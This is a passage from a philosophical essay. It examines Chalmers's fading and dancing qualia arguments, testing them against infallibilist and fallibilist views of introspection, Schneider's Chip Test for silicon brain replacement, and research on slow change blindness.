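Chalmers's version is the most useful here because he separates the judgments that contain an experience from the many that don't. He uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white. One day she sees something red. Chalmers distinguishes several concepts that she can then apply to the quality of her experience:

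- A relational concept, such as "the quality that red things usually cause in people". She had this one before she saw any colours.
- A demonstrative concept, "this quality, whatever it is".
- A direct concept, which she forms by attending to the quality and taking it up into her thought, so that the concept's content mirrors the quality.
- A standing concept, which she keeps after she shuts her eyes. It is usually coarser, because people are bad at holding exact shades in mind.

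A direct phenomenal belief joins the demonstrative concept to a direct concept, R, formed in the same act of attention, as in "this quality is R". Chalmers's incorrigibility thesis is that no such belief can be false. He admits that this follows from the definition, so the substantial claim is that people really form these beliefs. He pictures a direct concept as having a slot for an experience. If the experience changes quickly, the contents of the slot change just as quickly, so the belief never lags behind. The belief is also less trivial than "this is this", since it would be false if Mary were seeing green.

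Most beliefs about experience are not direct. When you think "I'm in pain" or "I'm having a red experience", you normally apply an old concept to a new experience, and you can apply the wrong one. Someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. Chalmers would say that any direct concept this person forms is a concept of coldness, and that the mistake is in classifying the sensation as hot. The thesis also does not cover negative beliefs, such as the belief that one is *not* having a certain experience.

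### From r0 to rn

At the start of the series, r0 looks at the players' uniforms, bright red fills the slot, and the direct judgment is true. If experience fades, a fainter quality fills the slot at each later stage. For Joe it is tepid pink, and he is right when he judges that he is experiencing *this*. If rn has no experience, nothing fills the slot. Chalmers describes a similar case, Zombie Mary, a physical duplicate of Mary who has no experience. He thinks her concept is most plausibly empty, so that her belief is either false or has no content that could be true or false.

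So there is a real difference between rn and any ri who still has experience. The skeptic can accept this without supposing that chips contribute anything to consciousness, since she can attribute all of Joe's remaining experience to his remaining neurons. The difference also holds throughout the fade-out stages, because some experience remains until the fading is over.

Alex Popescu, a reader who commented on the 2022 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, used this difference to answer Schwitzgebel. He takes the intended audience to be infallibilists who are also dualists, people who think experiences are nonphysical and form part of our direct judgments about them. These skeptics already accept that there is some consciousness at the intermediate stages. Popescu argues that this is enough, on their own view of introspection, for the intermediate people to introspect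 genuinely, so Chalmers need not give them any further reason to believe it.

The reply also works for some materialists, since Chalmers says one can accept his starting point and still hold that experience is physical. The reply is nearly right as a point about the reductio, which assumes a conscious ri.

It is only nearly right because a direct judgment takes more than an experience. The person must also attend to the experience and form a concept of it, and Chalmers leaves open whether this mental act consists of functioning, conscious thought or both. If functioning is enough, Joe can perform the act, because the chips preserve his functioning. But if the act requires conscious thought and the surgeons have replaced the neurons responsible for it, Joe might see pink without being able to form any direct judgment about the experience.

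### What an outsider can tell

Outside the reductio, we have to find out who is conscious. The infallibilist skeptic already suspects that rn's announcements come from something other than introspection. When ri announces the same thing, its words have the same pattern of causes and, late in the replacement, come from mostly the same hardware. She can count ri's announcement as introspective only if she already knows that ri has the experience, which is what she hoped to learn from the announcement.

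If genuine introspection cannot err, she therefore has no need to doubt its accuracy, but she has just as much reason to doubt that her own introspection is genuine. Similarly, knowing that genuine banknotes are always worth their face value doesn't help a shopkeeper who can't tell them from forgeries. In the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel argues that even a proof from first principles that introspection cannot err would leave open whether the people in the middle of the series were introspecting.

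Chalmers recognizes a similar limit. He points out that true mathematical beliefs couldn't have been false, but this is little help to someone who can't tell in advance which ones are true. He adds that people can be wrong about whether one of their beliefs is direct. His example is Nancy, who attends to a patch of colour as if it had one exact shade, when the left side is a slightly different red from the right. She has picked out no single quality, so she has no direct belief, though she may well think she has one.

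He suggests that such failures are rare, because they happen only when the person fails to pick out a quality. That may be true, but if rn has no experience, it never picks out a quality, and all its seeming direct judgments fail. The rarity of cases like Nancy's among ordinary people gives the skeptic no evidence about how often they occur in a brain full of chips.

The patient may be better placed than her observers to judge her own experience. Chalmers says that we are acquainted with our experiences, an especially close relation that can make some beliefs about them certain. Bayne, in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* (2001), argues that acquaintance can't deliver this certainty. According to Chalmers, one of Bayne's reasons is that acquaintance produces certainty only when other conditions hold, such as attention, and we can't be certain that they do. Chalmers replies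 that a person who attends to an experience can rule out its absence, whether or not she can be certain that her belief is certain.

If Chalmers is right, a patient undergoing Schneider's test could know that she was having *this* experience, whatever it was. Her friends would still have only her words as evidence, and she would say the same words even if her judgment contained no experience. She also couldn't tell from this knowledge whether the experience had faded since the morning.

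### How wrong would Joe still be?

Containment also creates a difficulty for the fading argument. The reductio depends on it being hard to believe that Joe is wrong about everything he experiences. But if his direct judgments contain his faint experiences, those judgments are true. He is right about the pink, the distant rumble and the mild twinge whenever he attends to them and thinks "*this*".

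These judgments could not alert Joe to the fading, either. His direct judgment is true of his pink experience and would have been just as true of a bright red one. Similarly, if you cut a string to the length of a table, then cut another after the table shrinks, each string will match the table when you cut it, so the match won't reveal the shrinkage. To notice a loss, Joe needs a judgment that relates his present experience to something else, and judgments of that kind can be false.

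Joe's words are one source of error. Chalmers suggests that "red", when we use it of experiences, can mean the quality that red things typically cause either in the speaker's community or in the speaker. If Joe lives among people with ordinary brains, he is wrong in the first sense to call his experience red. In the second sense, he is wrong soon after the operation, because red things have caused bright red in him for most of his life. After many years with the chips, red things might typically cause pink in him, and what he says could become true.

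The passage of time is a weaker excuse for Joe's mistaken comparisons between shades. He says that two reds look different when his experience of them is the same. Chalmers discusses the opposite mistake, in which someone attends to two different qualities and takes them to be one. Each direct judgment is then true, and only the further judgment that the qualities are identical is false. The same analysis fits Joe, who has two true direct judgments about one pink and a false belief that they concern different colours. Chalmers thinks that, unlike the public word "red", concepts of similarity and difference arguably don't get their reference from outside objects. If so, what Joe means by "different" would not change over the years.

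Joe is also wrong about the past when he says that the uniforms look as vivid as they did before the surgery. It is less clear whether he is wrong to apply his standing concept of bright red to his present experience. Chalmers doesn't settle what gives a standing concept its content, but mentions faint conscious ideas left over from the original experience and dispositions to recognize the quality when it recurs. Joe misapplies the concept if it still refers to the bright red he used to see, but if it refers to whatever he is now disposed to recognize, it may have come to refer to pink.

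Finally, he may be wrong about what is missing. Suppose that his visual experience has gone but his headache remains. His thought "I'm seeing *this*" no longer contains a visual experience for "this" to refer to. His belief that he has lost nothing is a negative belief, and containment doesn't guarantee that it is true.

So Joe is still wrong, but about less. He is right about each quality he attends to, though he may misname it, and he is wrong about how it compares with the quality beside it and with what he saw last year. Someone who expects a burn misclassifies a cold sensation for a moment, whereas Joe makes a similar mistake all day about colours in plain view. His case is still strange, but it is harder to call him "utterly out of touch", as Chalmers did.

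Chalmers could argue that Joe's error is strange after all. On his account, someone who grasps two qualities through direct or standing concepts understands what each is like. If Joe has a concept of this pink and a concept of bright red, he should be able to tell by thought alone that they are different qualities. Since he can't, his reasoning seems to have failed, which is worse than a slip of introspection. But if so, he is not fully rational, and a principle about rational beings doesn't cover him.

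In 1995 Chalmers inferred that Joe is rational because Joe's processes work as well as r0's. His 2003 account makes this inference doubtful, because on that account the content of some beliefs depends partly on experience. If experience can fade while functioning stays the same, the content of these beliefs can change too. Beliefs that fit together in r0 could then conflict in Joe, even though his processes work just as well.

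### The patient who notices but cannot say so

In the passage that Chalmers quotes from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, a patient notices his experience shrinking and is amazed that he is losing control of his behaviour. He wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice describe a red object, yet he has no false beliefs about his experience.

If this could happen, Joe would know that his experience was fading, and only his speech would be wrong. Chalmers replied that an unchanged functional organization leaves no room for the extra beliefs. The surviving neurons work as before, and Searle is surely not suggesting that the chips support the extra beliefs. The only other source would be some magical interaction between neurons and silicon that never shows up in processing.

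Chalmers can just about imagine that new hardware might change a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it much harder to accept that it could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" The rules linking thoughts to brains would then be arbitrary, because the same organization would produce delight in neurons but despair in silicon.

Chalmers's later account, however, allows some beliefs to differ without any difference in functioning. He compares Mary with Inverted Mary, who functions exactly like her but sees green where Mary sees red, and concludes that their direct beliefs have different contents. But these beliefs differ only in which colour they are about. Inverted Mary's thought has the same form as Mary's, and she has no urge to scream. Searle's patient needs thoughts and desires that r0 doesn't have in any form, such as the thought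 that he can't see anything and the wish to say so. A judgment that contains the experience doesn't provide these further thoughts and desires.

Searle's case requires beliefs that do not depend on functional organization at all. Popescu, in his comment on *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that dualists about experience should accept this and be dualists "all the way down". If experience is nonphysical and thought is physical, he thinks, it is hard to see how our thoughts could be connected to our experience. If thoughts are nonphysical too, they could change while the brain's organization stayed the same, and the patient could notice his blindness. Schwitzgebel replied that they basically agreed, and that Chalmers's account of judgments about experience undermines his whole view.

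A serious drawback of Popescu's dualist view is that the patient's thoughts no longer control what he says. For someone considering Schneider's test, this would be the worst outcome, because the patient would introspect genuinely and accurately, yet the surgeons would hear him say that all was well.

At the other extreme, a philosopher might hold that a belief about experience is only a set of dispositions to speak, act and reason in certain ways. Gertler discusses a similar challenge to her own approach, that having a concept of an experience just *is* having certain dispositions. If beliefs are only dispositions, Searle's patient is impossible, and so is a judgment that contains an experience of pink. Joe then believes exactly what r0 believes, and his error is as large as Chalmers said. In 1995 Chalmers relied on what he called a "functional construal of judgment" when he said that Joe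 judges himself to have experiences he lacks. A defender of the fading argument therefore has to choose, because the purely functional view that makes Joe's error largest also makes containment false, and containment then can't show that ri introspects.

Beliefs about experience might also fade along with the experience. Chalmers says it is far from obvious that zombies have any beliefs, since having beliefs might require a capacity for consciousness. If so, the chips could remove beliefs without adding new ones, and his reply to Searle, which concerns only new beliefs, would not rule this out. Joe's talk of brilliant uniforms would express less and less of a belief as the surgery went on, and rn's would express none. Joe would become massively wrong only if his beliefs outlasted the experiences they were about.

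### Could a rational person be blind to her own mind?

Sydney Shoemaker tried to rule out self-ignorance without claiming that the judgment contains the experience. Schwitzgebel writes in *Self-Ignorance* that much of Shoemaker's work aims mainly to show that certain sorts of error are impossible. Shoemaker imagines a self-blind person, who is rational and understands what pains and beliefs are, but can learn about her own only as other people do, for example by watching how she behaves. He argues that no such person is possible, because her rationality would lead her to seek relief when in pain and answer sensibly when asked how she felt. She would behave just as someone with ordinary self-knowledge does, so we would have no reason to say that she lacked it.

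*Infallible Introspection* presents a milder version of Shoemaker's view, which allows mistakes about the *way* in which one is conscious of something but not about *what* one is conscious of. On this version, Joe could fail to notice the fading if it makes him more dimly conscious of the same red and dimness counts as a way of being conscious, but not if it replaces red with pink.

Even the stronger version doesn't give the skeptic a way to distinguish ri from rn. Shoemaker infers self-knowledge from rational behaviour, and rn behaves as rationally as r0 does.

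## Does it help if the introspecting part is still biological?

A patient behaves the same way at every stage of the series, so behaviour gives the skeptic no reason to trust ri over rn. But whatever does the introspecting in rn is silicon, while at many intermediate stages it is the same living tissue that did the introspecting in r0, whom nearly everyone trusts when he says he has a headache. A skeptic could therefore hold that ri has a genuine introspector and that rn may have only a copy of one.

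This reason assumes nothing in favour of silicon, and it should appeal to someone who suspects that biology matters to experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel come close to it in a parenthesis, where they write that if surgeons replaced the part of the brain that introspects, maybe no introspection would occur, at least if introspection has to be a conscious process. That suggests trusting the patient as long as the surgeons leave that part alone. But in their main example the surgeons leave it alone, and the patient's introspection may still be mistaken.

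### The introspection module

Suppose the brain contains an introspection module, M, that sends query signals to other regions, A, B and C. Their return signals help produce a judgment about whether experience has changed. Region B normally hosts the experience of thirst. Surgeons suppress B magnetically and let a silicon chip take over its work, including its communication with M.

When M queries B, the chip returns the signal that B would have sent. The 2020 article requires only a very similar signal, but in the 2022 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* the signal is exactly the same, because the chips are perfect functional copies. M then produces the judgment it would have produced before the surgery, and the patient sincerely reports that she is as thirsty as ever. As far as she can tell, she has checked carefully and got it right, but she is wrong if the chip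 hosts no experience.

The engineers wanted to replace B without any loss of function, not to fool her, so the chip sends M and every other region the usual signals. To make the signal to M reveal a loss of experience, they would have to know whether the chip hosts any experience, and then build a chip that works differently from B.

The model explains how a healthy person could be wrong about something as easy to judge as whether she is thirsty. It assumes that signals can occur without the experience that normally accompanies them. Chalmers could object to this, but the skeptic already takes the possibility seriously, since she doubts that rn has any experience even though it has all of r0's signals. The model also assumes that the patient's judgment depends on the signals M receives. Chalmers cannot consistently deny this, because he answered Searle by arguing that the surviving neurons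 could not support any new beliefs. If so, an intact M cannot produce the belief that the thirst has gone, and keeping M biological helps to guarantee that the patient will notice nothing.

### The red tree

In the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel compares this kind of error with an error of sight. You are looking at a green tree fifty feet away in good light, and your vision is reliable. Someone replaces the tree with a red one and adds a mechanism that converts all the red light to green before it reaches you. You unsurprisingly judge that the tree is green. This mistake doesn't mean that anything is wrong with your eyes, and examining them wouldn't reveal the tree's colour.

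Schwitzgebel uses the comparison against Dancing Qualia, in which one experience replaces another. A closer match for fading would be a mechanism that kept sending you green light after someone cut down the tree. In both cases, a healthy eye gives the wrong result because of something that happened before the light reached it. M is in the same position when it receives signals from a chip.

The comparison works only if introspecting an experience is like seeing an object, so that something could come between the introspection and the experience. *Perceptual experience* (Hill, 2022) likens being introspected to being seen, a property an item has when a subject stands in a relation of awareness to it. Defenders of containment would reject the comparison, because nothing can come between an experience and a judgment that has the experience as a part. So fallibilists should find the red tree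 comparison persuasive, but the infallibilist skeptic needs her separate doubt about whether ri is introspecting at all.

### Replacing the introspector last or first

Chalmers has the chips spread through groups of neighbouring neurons but doesn't say where they start. To see what difference the order makes, suppose that region A hosts the experience of colour, B hosts thirst and C hosts a headache, each without help from the others. A fourth part, M, produces the introspective judgments about these experiences. The surgeons replace one whole part at a time, so r4, the brain after the fourth replacement, is fully replaced.

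The last two columns of each table give the verdict of a skeptic who thinks that introspection can err but must be a conscious process. She isn't certain that chips lack experience, so she says only that a report *may* be wrong. First, the surgeons replace M last:

| Stage | Still biological | Signals M gets | Report | Genuine? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | A, B, C, M | Normal | Vivid colours, thirst and headache | Yes | Yes |
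| r1 | A, C, M | The same, with B's from a chip | The same | Yes | May be wrong about thirst |
| r2 | C, M | The same, with A's and B's from chips | The same | Yes | May be wrong about thirst and colours |
| r3 | M | The same, all from chips | The same | Yes | May be wrong about all three |
| r4 | Nothing | The same, all from chips | The same | In doubt | May be wrong about all three |

Now they start with M:

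| Stage | Still biological | Signals M gets | Report | Genuine? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | A, B, C, M | Normal | Vivid colours, thirst and headache | Yes | Yes |
| r1 | A, B, C | The same, but M is now a chip | The same | In doubt | Her words are true |
| r2 | A, C | The same, with B's from a chip | The same | In doubt | May be wrong about thirst |
| r3 | C | The same, with A's and B's from chips | The same | In doubt | May be wrong about thirst and colours |
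| r4 | Nothing | The same, all from chips | The same | In doubt | May be wrong about all three |

If surgeons replace M last, the introspector survives until the final swap. If M made up one percent of the brain, it could still be entirely biological after they had replaced the other 99 percent. But the skeptic has reason to doubt the patient's accuracy from the first swap onwards. By r3 she may have nothing left but conscious thoughts about colours, thirst and a headache, none of which she still experiences.

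When M is replaced first, the patient at r1 still has all three experiences and correctly reports having them. The skeptic doubts only that these reports come from introspection. A hospital monitor can display the right pulse without being conscious of anything, and the silicon M may be reporting thirst in the same way.

So the accuracy of an introspective report depends on whether the regions that send the signals still host the experiences. A biological introspecting part is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy.

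Some fallibilists would fill in the "Genuine?" column differently. If introspection is just a process that gathers information about one's mental states, a silicon M gathers it as well as a living one. A fallibilist who holds this view should allow that rn still introspects after the surgeons replace M, so M's being alive doesn't distinguish ri from rn. Only a skeptic who thinks that introspection has to be conscious, or at least biological, can use the proposed reason for trusting ri.

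A narrower version of the argument is stronger. At r2, M and region C are both untouched, so the skeptic can trust what the patient says about her headache. This reason for trusting r2 doesn't apply to r4, requires no assumptions about chips, and supports the truth of the report as well as its genuineness. But it covers only experiences that haven't begun to fade, and Chalmers needs the patient to be right about the ones that would be fading. Once chips start to take over C, the skeptic has the same doubt about the headache as about the thirst.

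Chalmers needs only one order of replacement in which the patient's error would be too strange to believe. If M is replaced last, the skeptic can blame the error on the signals M receives. If M is replaced first, she can say that the patient has stopped introspecting. If the surgeons replace neurons at random, some of the signals will come from chips and chips will also do some of the judging, so she can combine the two explanations. In discussing Dancing Qualia, Schwitzgebel puts the burden on Chalmers to show that no such combination would work, and the same seems fair here.

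### Two other ways to divide the work

In the tables, M is assumed to report on experiences located elsewhere. Schwitzgebel also considers a rival model in which M's own contents determine what the person experiences, so if M represents red, the person necessarily experiences red. Replacing B would then do no harm, because the patient would keep feeling thirst as long as a living M represented it.

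If M's contents settle what the patient experiences, she is guaranteed to be right about her experience while M is intact, which makes this look like the best case for trusting a living introspector. However, her experience can't fade until the surgeons start replacing M, and from then on her introspector is partly silicon.

Schwitzgebel argues that the patient might not notice the change when it happened. You might see one shade of maroon, blink, and then see a slightly different one without noticing, because your colour concepts and your memory for colour are too coarse. He admits that a change from red to green is far larger, but argues that a patient whose new M represented everything just as the old one did would have no concept or memory suited to registering the difference. The maroon example shows that people can miss a change because they lack the right concept, but it gives little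 reason to believe they could miss one as large as red to green.

The tables also assume that each region hosts its experience by itself. Mogensen rejects this, holding that the parts of an experience are conscious only within the whole. He contrasts the surgery with ordinary blindness from damage to the visual cortex. In that kind of blindness, the remaining regions take part in a pattern of brain activity that lacks visual information. In the surgical patient, the visual information is still present, but chips carry some of it, so it may become unclear whether the whole assembly counts as brain activity.

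If Mogensen is right, M's activity would be no more certain to be conscious than the rest of the patient's brain activity, even if M is still biological. It would be conscious only if the whole pattern of activity was, and that pattern now includes the activity of a chip.

### What the fallibilist skeptic can say

Udell and Schwitzgebel call the module a cartoon, and the 2024 post places it in the pineal gland, which Descartes took to be the seat of the soul. They claim the same trouble would arise on more realistic accounts. Their examples of fallibilist accounts are works by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, Alvin Goldman, Christopher Hill and Schwitzgebel, published between 2003 and 2012.

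Introspection resembles M more on some of these accounts than on others. Nichols and Stich propose dedicated mechanisms for monitoring one's own mind. Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that introspective judgments come from many processes, in a mixture that changes from one occasion to the next.

A fallibilist skeptic doesn't need to think that ordinary people introspect badly, and can accept everything r0 says about his headache and his thirst. Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make gross errors about their current experience even when they reflect on it at length. He asks, for instance, whether emotional experience is entirely bodily and whether joy has a common core. But he says in 2024 that his objection to Chalmers doesn't depend on this claim.

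But she also thinks that rn may introspect and get the answer wrong. If that can happen in rn, it can happen in ri, even with M intact.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that chips support experience. The patient's report of thirst at r1 should not change her estimate, because a perfect chip would have led to the same report whether or not chips support experience. She can stay at 50 percent without believing that the patient is wrong.

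It wouldn't help her to learn that experience fades early, while the patient is still mostly biological. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that a fallibilist would still need a reason to think introspection could detect the change. In the first table, for example, the thirst may vanish at r1, when three of the four parts are alive, and M has no way to detect the loss.

To trust the report of thirst, the skeptic would need to believe that signals from the chip in B come with thirst, as signals from the living B did. Anything that persuaded her of this would probably also remove her doubts about rn.

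### Does the brain have an introspector?

Knowing whether any part of the brain does M's job would be useful, but experience and the ability to report it are hard to study separately. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block asks how researchers could separate the neural basis of experience from the machinery for reporting it. The obvious method, studying the brains of people in clear cases where they are completely confident about what they experience, may not separate the two, because these people can also report the experience and the machinery for reporting it may be active too. A scan of a confident subject could show the equivalent of region B, the equivalent of M, or both.

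Theories of consciousness differ on whether introspection is separate from the experience it reports. Dehaene, whose research Mogensen draws on, associates conscious experience with synchronized activity that binds populations of neurons across the brain. If the activity that makes something conscious also makes it available for report, there may be no separate introspecting part for surgeons to spare. (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain architecture would not be conscious.) Lamme's theory fits better with a separate introspective module. If activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, then introspecting and reporting that experience must take some further process, which surgeons might leave intact when they replace the visual areas.

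Psychologists have studied a related ability, metacognition, by asking people to judge something they see and then rate their confidence in that judgment. This research links metacognition to the front of the prefrontal cortex. Patients with damage there can become worse at assessing their visual judgments without becoming worse at assessing their memories. This suggests that some brain tissue is specialized for self-assessment, but that no single region handles all of it. The evidence bears only indirectly on Joe, because knowing whether you identified a pattern correctly is different from knowing how vivid it looked.

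If introspection is spread through the brain, the surgeons will soon replace part of it. Suppose that one introspective judgment depends on just 100 scattered neurons, and that the surgeons have replaced a random 5 percent of the brain's neurons. The chance that all 100 are still original is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. From then on, the skeptic can rarely say that ri's introspector is fully biological, only that it is more biological than rn's. She would then be relying on how much of the original brain is left, and would need to explain why a larger share deserves more trust.

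Chalmers's critics also have a harder case to make if introspection is distributed across the brain. If it is a separate module, the patient's mistake is easy to explain, because the module can be intact and still receive a misleading signal. If the same tissue hosts the experience and produces the judgment, no such signal passes between them, and the red tree is a poor comparison. The critics can still say that chips would produce the same judgment whether or not they hosted any experience, but this only repeats the skeptic's original suspicion about silicon. It doesn't independently explain how a healthy person could be so wrong, as a misleading signal would.

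## Would a gradual loss of consciousness be noticed?

Schneider's Chip Test has the patient check for a loss of consciousness after each small replacement. This suggests two more reasons to trust ri. Small steps give the patient many chances to catch a loss that a sudden switch to silicon would hide. The loss might also begin early, while her brain is still nearly all r0's.

### Small steps and repeated checks

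If silicon can't support experience, replacing the whole brain all at once leaves no one conscious to notice the loss. After one small replacement, though, the patient is still conscious and can compare how the room looked a minute ago with how it looks now. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that "gradualness is no assurance against error", and that people sometimes fall into error more easily when it happens slowly.

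Simple arithmetic shows how a patient could lose consciousness gradually without noticing. Suppose we could measure how vivid her experience is, and she notices a drop only if it is at least 2 percent of the original level. If each of 20 operations removes 5 percent of that level, she will notice the first loss. If each of 100 operations removes 1 percent, she will never notice a loss by comparing her experience just before and after an operation, even though she will have no experience left at the end. Schneider's test calls for replacing very small pieces, but smaller pieces make each loss harder to notice.

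The patient could compare her current experience with her experience before the first operation, so that the difference would be large, but she would have to rely on memory. *How to Accidentally Become a Zombie Robot* (Schwitzgebel, 2016) describes how memory could mislead her. In its thought experiment, a company called iBrain scans your brain while you are sedated, runs a silicon copy of it in a robot, and then gives your biological brain memories of what the robot did. You wake up and announce that you were conscious in the robot, but you might have the same memories even if the robot had experienced nothing. Schwitzgebel thinks it would take "a lot of philosophical fortitude" to stay skeptical after many trial runs.

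He adds that the same thing could happen with one part of the brain at a time. In the version of the Chip Test that Udell and Schwitzgebel describe, the surgeons suppress a region only temporarily, so the patient might hope to learn something when they switch it back on. But if a chip takes over from her thirst region for ten minutes and sends her memory the signals the region would have sent, she will remember ten minutes of thirst whether or not she felt any.

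Knowing what to look for doesn't help either. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) considers a patient who accepts integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts act on one another as a whole. Two of the theory's leading supporters, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, have argued for a position that implies consciousness would fade as digital parts replaced the neurons. A patient who agreed with them would expect to fade and would presumably check very carefully, but he would still insist that he was conscious.

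### Would the loss begin early?

If experience began to fade after the first few operations, the patient checking for it would still be almost entirely biological. But the obvious reason to trust her then is also a reason to think she hasn't lost anything yet. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, Schneider trusts patients after a single swap partly because intelligence and consciousness plausibly come from many parts of the brain working together, so replacing one small part shouldn't end either. By the same reasoning, the first few swaps should remove little of the patient's experience, and most of the fading should come later. Chalmers likewise presumes that the very early members of the series have experiences much like his own.

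The surgeons could still cause an early loss of one kind of experience by choosing where to start. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that experience depends equally on all areas of the brain, and suggests that colour experience might depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex. If the surgeons began there, and silicon couldn't support experience, the patient would lose her experience of colour while almost all of her brain was still biological.

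So a defender can easily construct a case of early loss, at least for colour experience. But the chip would still send the usual signals, so the patient would be no better able to detect the loss than if it came late.

### What people miss when things change slowly

Psychologists have found that people often miss large changes in what they see, a phenomenon called change blindness. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment by Simons and Levin in which a researcher started a conversation with a pedestrian. Workmen then carried a door between them, and another person took the researcher's place behind it. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the switch.

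A sudden visual change normally produces a burst of signal where it occurs, which people readily detect. An interruption can mask that burst, even one as brief as an eye movement or a screen going blank for about a tenth of a second. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) showed that people can also miss a change without any interruption if it happens gradually.

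A later experiment tested gradual changes in facial expression in realistic scenes. Only 15 percent of observers noticed the change within a single trial, and the detection rate was about a third of the rate for changes that coincided with an interruption. *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* cites similar results for drifting colours, rotating scenes and ageing faces. Attentive observers miss even large changes of this kind in the middle of their view. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, caution that little research has examined slow change blindness.

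This is a problem for anyone who relies on small steps, since it shows that people can miss a slow change they would easily have seen if it had happened all at once. But the observers missed changes in a picture, which may not be the same as missing changes in their own experience. *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* proposes that a slowly changing object looks more like its earlier self than it is. If so, an observer's experience lags behind the picture, and she may be right that it looks much the same to her. She would resemble Joe only if her experience had kept up with the picture and she had still missed the change.

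Glaucoma may be a closer parallel, because people with it do lose something. The disease damages the optic nerve, usually over years, and many patients don't notice that they have lost parts of their side vision. An eye clinic can find the loss by asking a patient to look straight ahead and press a button whenever she sees a small light. She misses the lights that appear in the damaged parts of her visual field.

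No such test would work on Joe, because he would press the button for every light. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* points out that comparing the scene before and after a change should readily reveal the change, even to someone who missed it as it happened. Such an observer can look at the first and last pictures side by side, and a glaucoma patient can look at her test results. Joe can't put his present experience next to his old one, and any functional test will show that his vision is perfect.

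So these cases give only limited support to the claim that Joe could exist. They show that people can fail to notice a loss, but in each case the loss affects what the person can do. The cases count more strongly against the defender of small steps, who relies on people's ordinary ability to notice gradual change.

### Falling asleep

Chalmers contrasts Joe with someone falling asleep, whose judgments change as her experience fades. He allows that if she started to dream, she might believe she was wide awake and having intense experiences, but then she very likely would be having intense experiences.

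Falling asleep is a poor example of noticing a loss, though, because people rarely notice the moment it happens. A patient who lost consciousness this way during the Chip Test might never report it. The example does show that experience and confident judgment can fade together.

When someone falls asleep, her experience and her judgments about it may fade together because they have a common cause. The activity of her whole brain changes, including whatever produces those judgments. In Joe, that machinery keeps running as before. Falling asleep therefore can't show whether a judgment would follow a change in experience if the rest of the brain's functioning stayed the same.

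### Flipping the switch

Chalmers has a second argument, Dancing Qualia, in which the change is sudden and the subject is paying full attention. He designed it to show that a silicon isomorph would have the *same* experiences as the original person, not just some experiences. The fading argument can't establish this, because if the original person saw red and the isomorph saw blue, the people in between might see intermediate colours and could still be right that their experiences were intense and differed from one another.

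Chalmers starts by supposing that an isomorph sees blue where the original person sees red. He then imagines surgeons replacing the brain in stages, 10 percent at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one neighbouring pair of stages must differ enough for someone who had both experiences to notice. Chalmers takes himself as one member of such a pair and calls the other Bill. Their brains differ only in one circuit, which is made of neurons in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.

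Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the original. Both circuits receive the same inputs, but only one at a time affects the rest of the brain. Before the switch flips, Chalmers sees a red apple. Afterwards he is essentially Bill, so the apple looks blue. If someone keeps flipping the switch, the colours "dance" before his eyes. But his functional organization is the same as it would have been without the flips, so he doesn't exclaim or even look surprised. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that he could miss such a change while attending to it, and concludes that the two circuits must produce the same experience.

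The same method works if silicon produces less experience instead of different experience. The experience of the apple would then go from vivid to tepid and back. Chalmers considers this "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading, because the change is immediate and striking.

The switch removes several possible explanations for Joe's mistake. The subject doesn't have to remember how things looked last year, and his error can't have developed gradually. If colour experience depends on a small area of the brain, he can also be almost entirely biological, so the skeptic can't blame the mistake on extensive replacement. Chalmers doesn't want the circuit to be too large, because if it made up half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare with his current one.

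Sudden changes are easy to notice in ordinary life because they produce a burst of signal. Switching to the new circuit produces no such burst, because the new circuit sends the rest of the brain what the old one would have sent. The switch is like a change made to a picture during a perfectly timed interruption. Its suddenness will help the subject only if he can respond to a change in experience without any change in signals, which the skeptic doubts.

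Full attention is also a less reliable safeguard against missing a change than it seems. *Demystifying visual awareness* describes an experiment in which people watched a film of two women talking at a table. Between cuts, one woman's scarf disappeared, the other's arms moved and their plates changed. Viewers who weren't expecting changes often missed them, although they were probably paying attention to the women. This is quite different from failing to notice an apple change from red to blue while you stare at it. Chalmers concedes only that an inversion might go unnoticed at the unattended fringes of the visual field, and he finds it unattractive to suppose that experience follows functional organization in the centre of attention but not at the edges.

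In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel again appeals to the limits of the subject's concepts and memory. To notice that the apple has changed colour, the subject has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago. The neural circuit led him to classify the apple as red and remember it that way, and after the flip the silicon circuit also leads him to classify it as red, so his memory matches what he now reports seeing. This explains why he wouldn't notice even a large change, provided that memory and classification work through signals that the chip can reproduce.

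Chalmers could say that this treats memory too much like a filing system, and that someone who sees blue right after red must be aware of the contrast. But whenever people have noticed such a contrast, the signals in their brains have changed too. The switch makes the subject's error look much stranger than Joe's, and some people may reasonably doubt that it could happen. But the switch doesn't give the skeptic a way to avoid the error.

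Schwitzgebel also raises a smaller objection but sets it aside. A brain with a switch and a spare circuit isn't quite a functional isomorph of one without them, and if experience depends on the whole system, that difference might affect it. Chalmers thinks the idle circuit makes no difference to his experience because it plays no part in his processing.

Flipping the switch many times would be very persuasive to the subject, like the trial runs at iBrain. Chalmers predicts that he would be more convinced than ever that experience depends on functional organization. But he would be equally convinced if his colour experiences had been changing with every flip.

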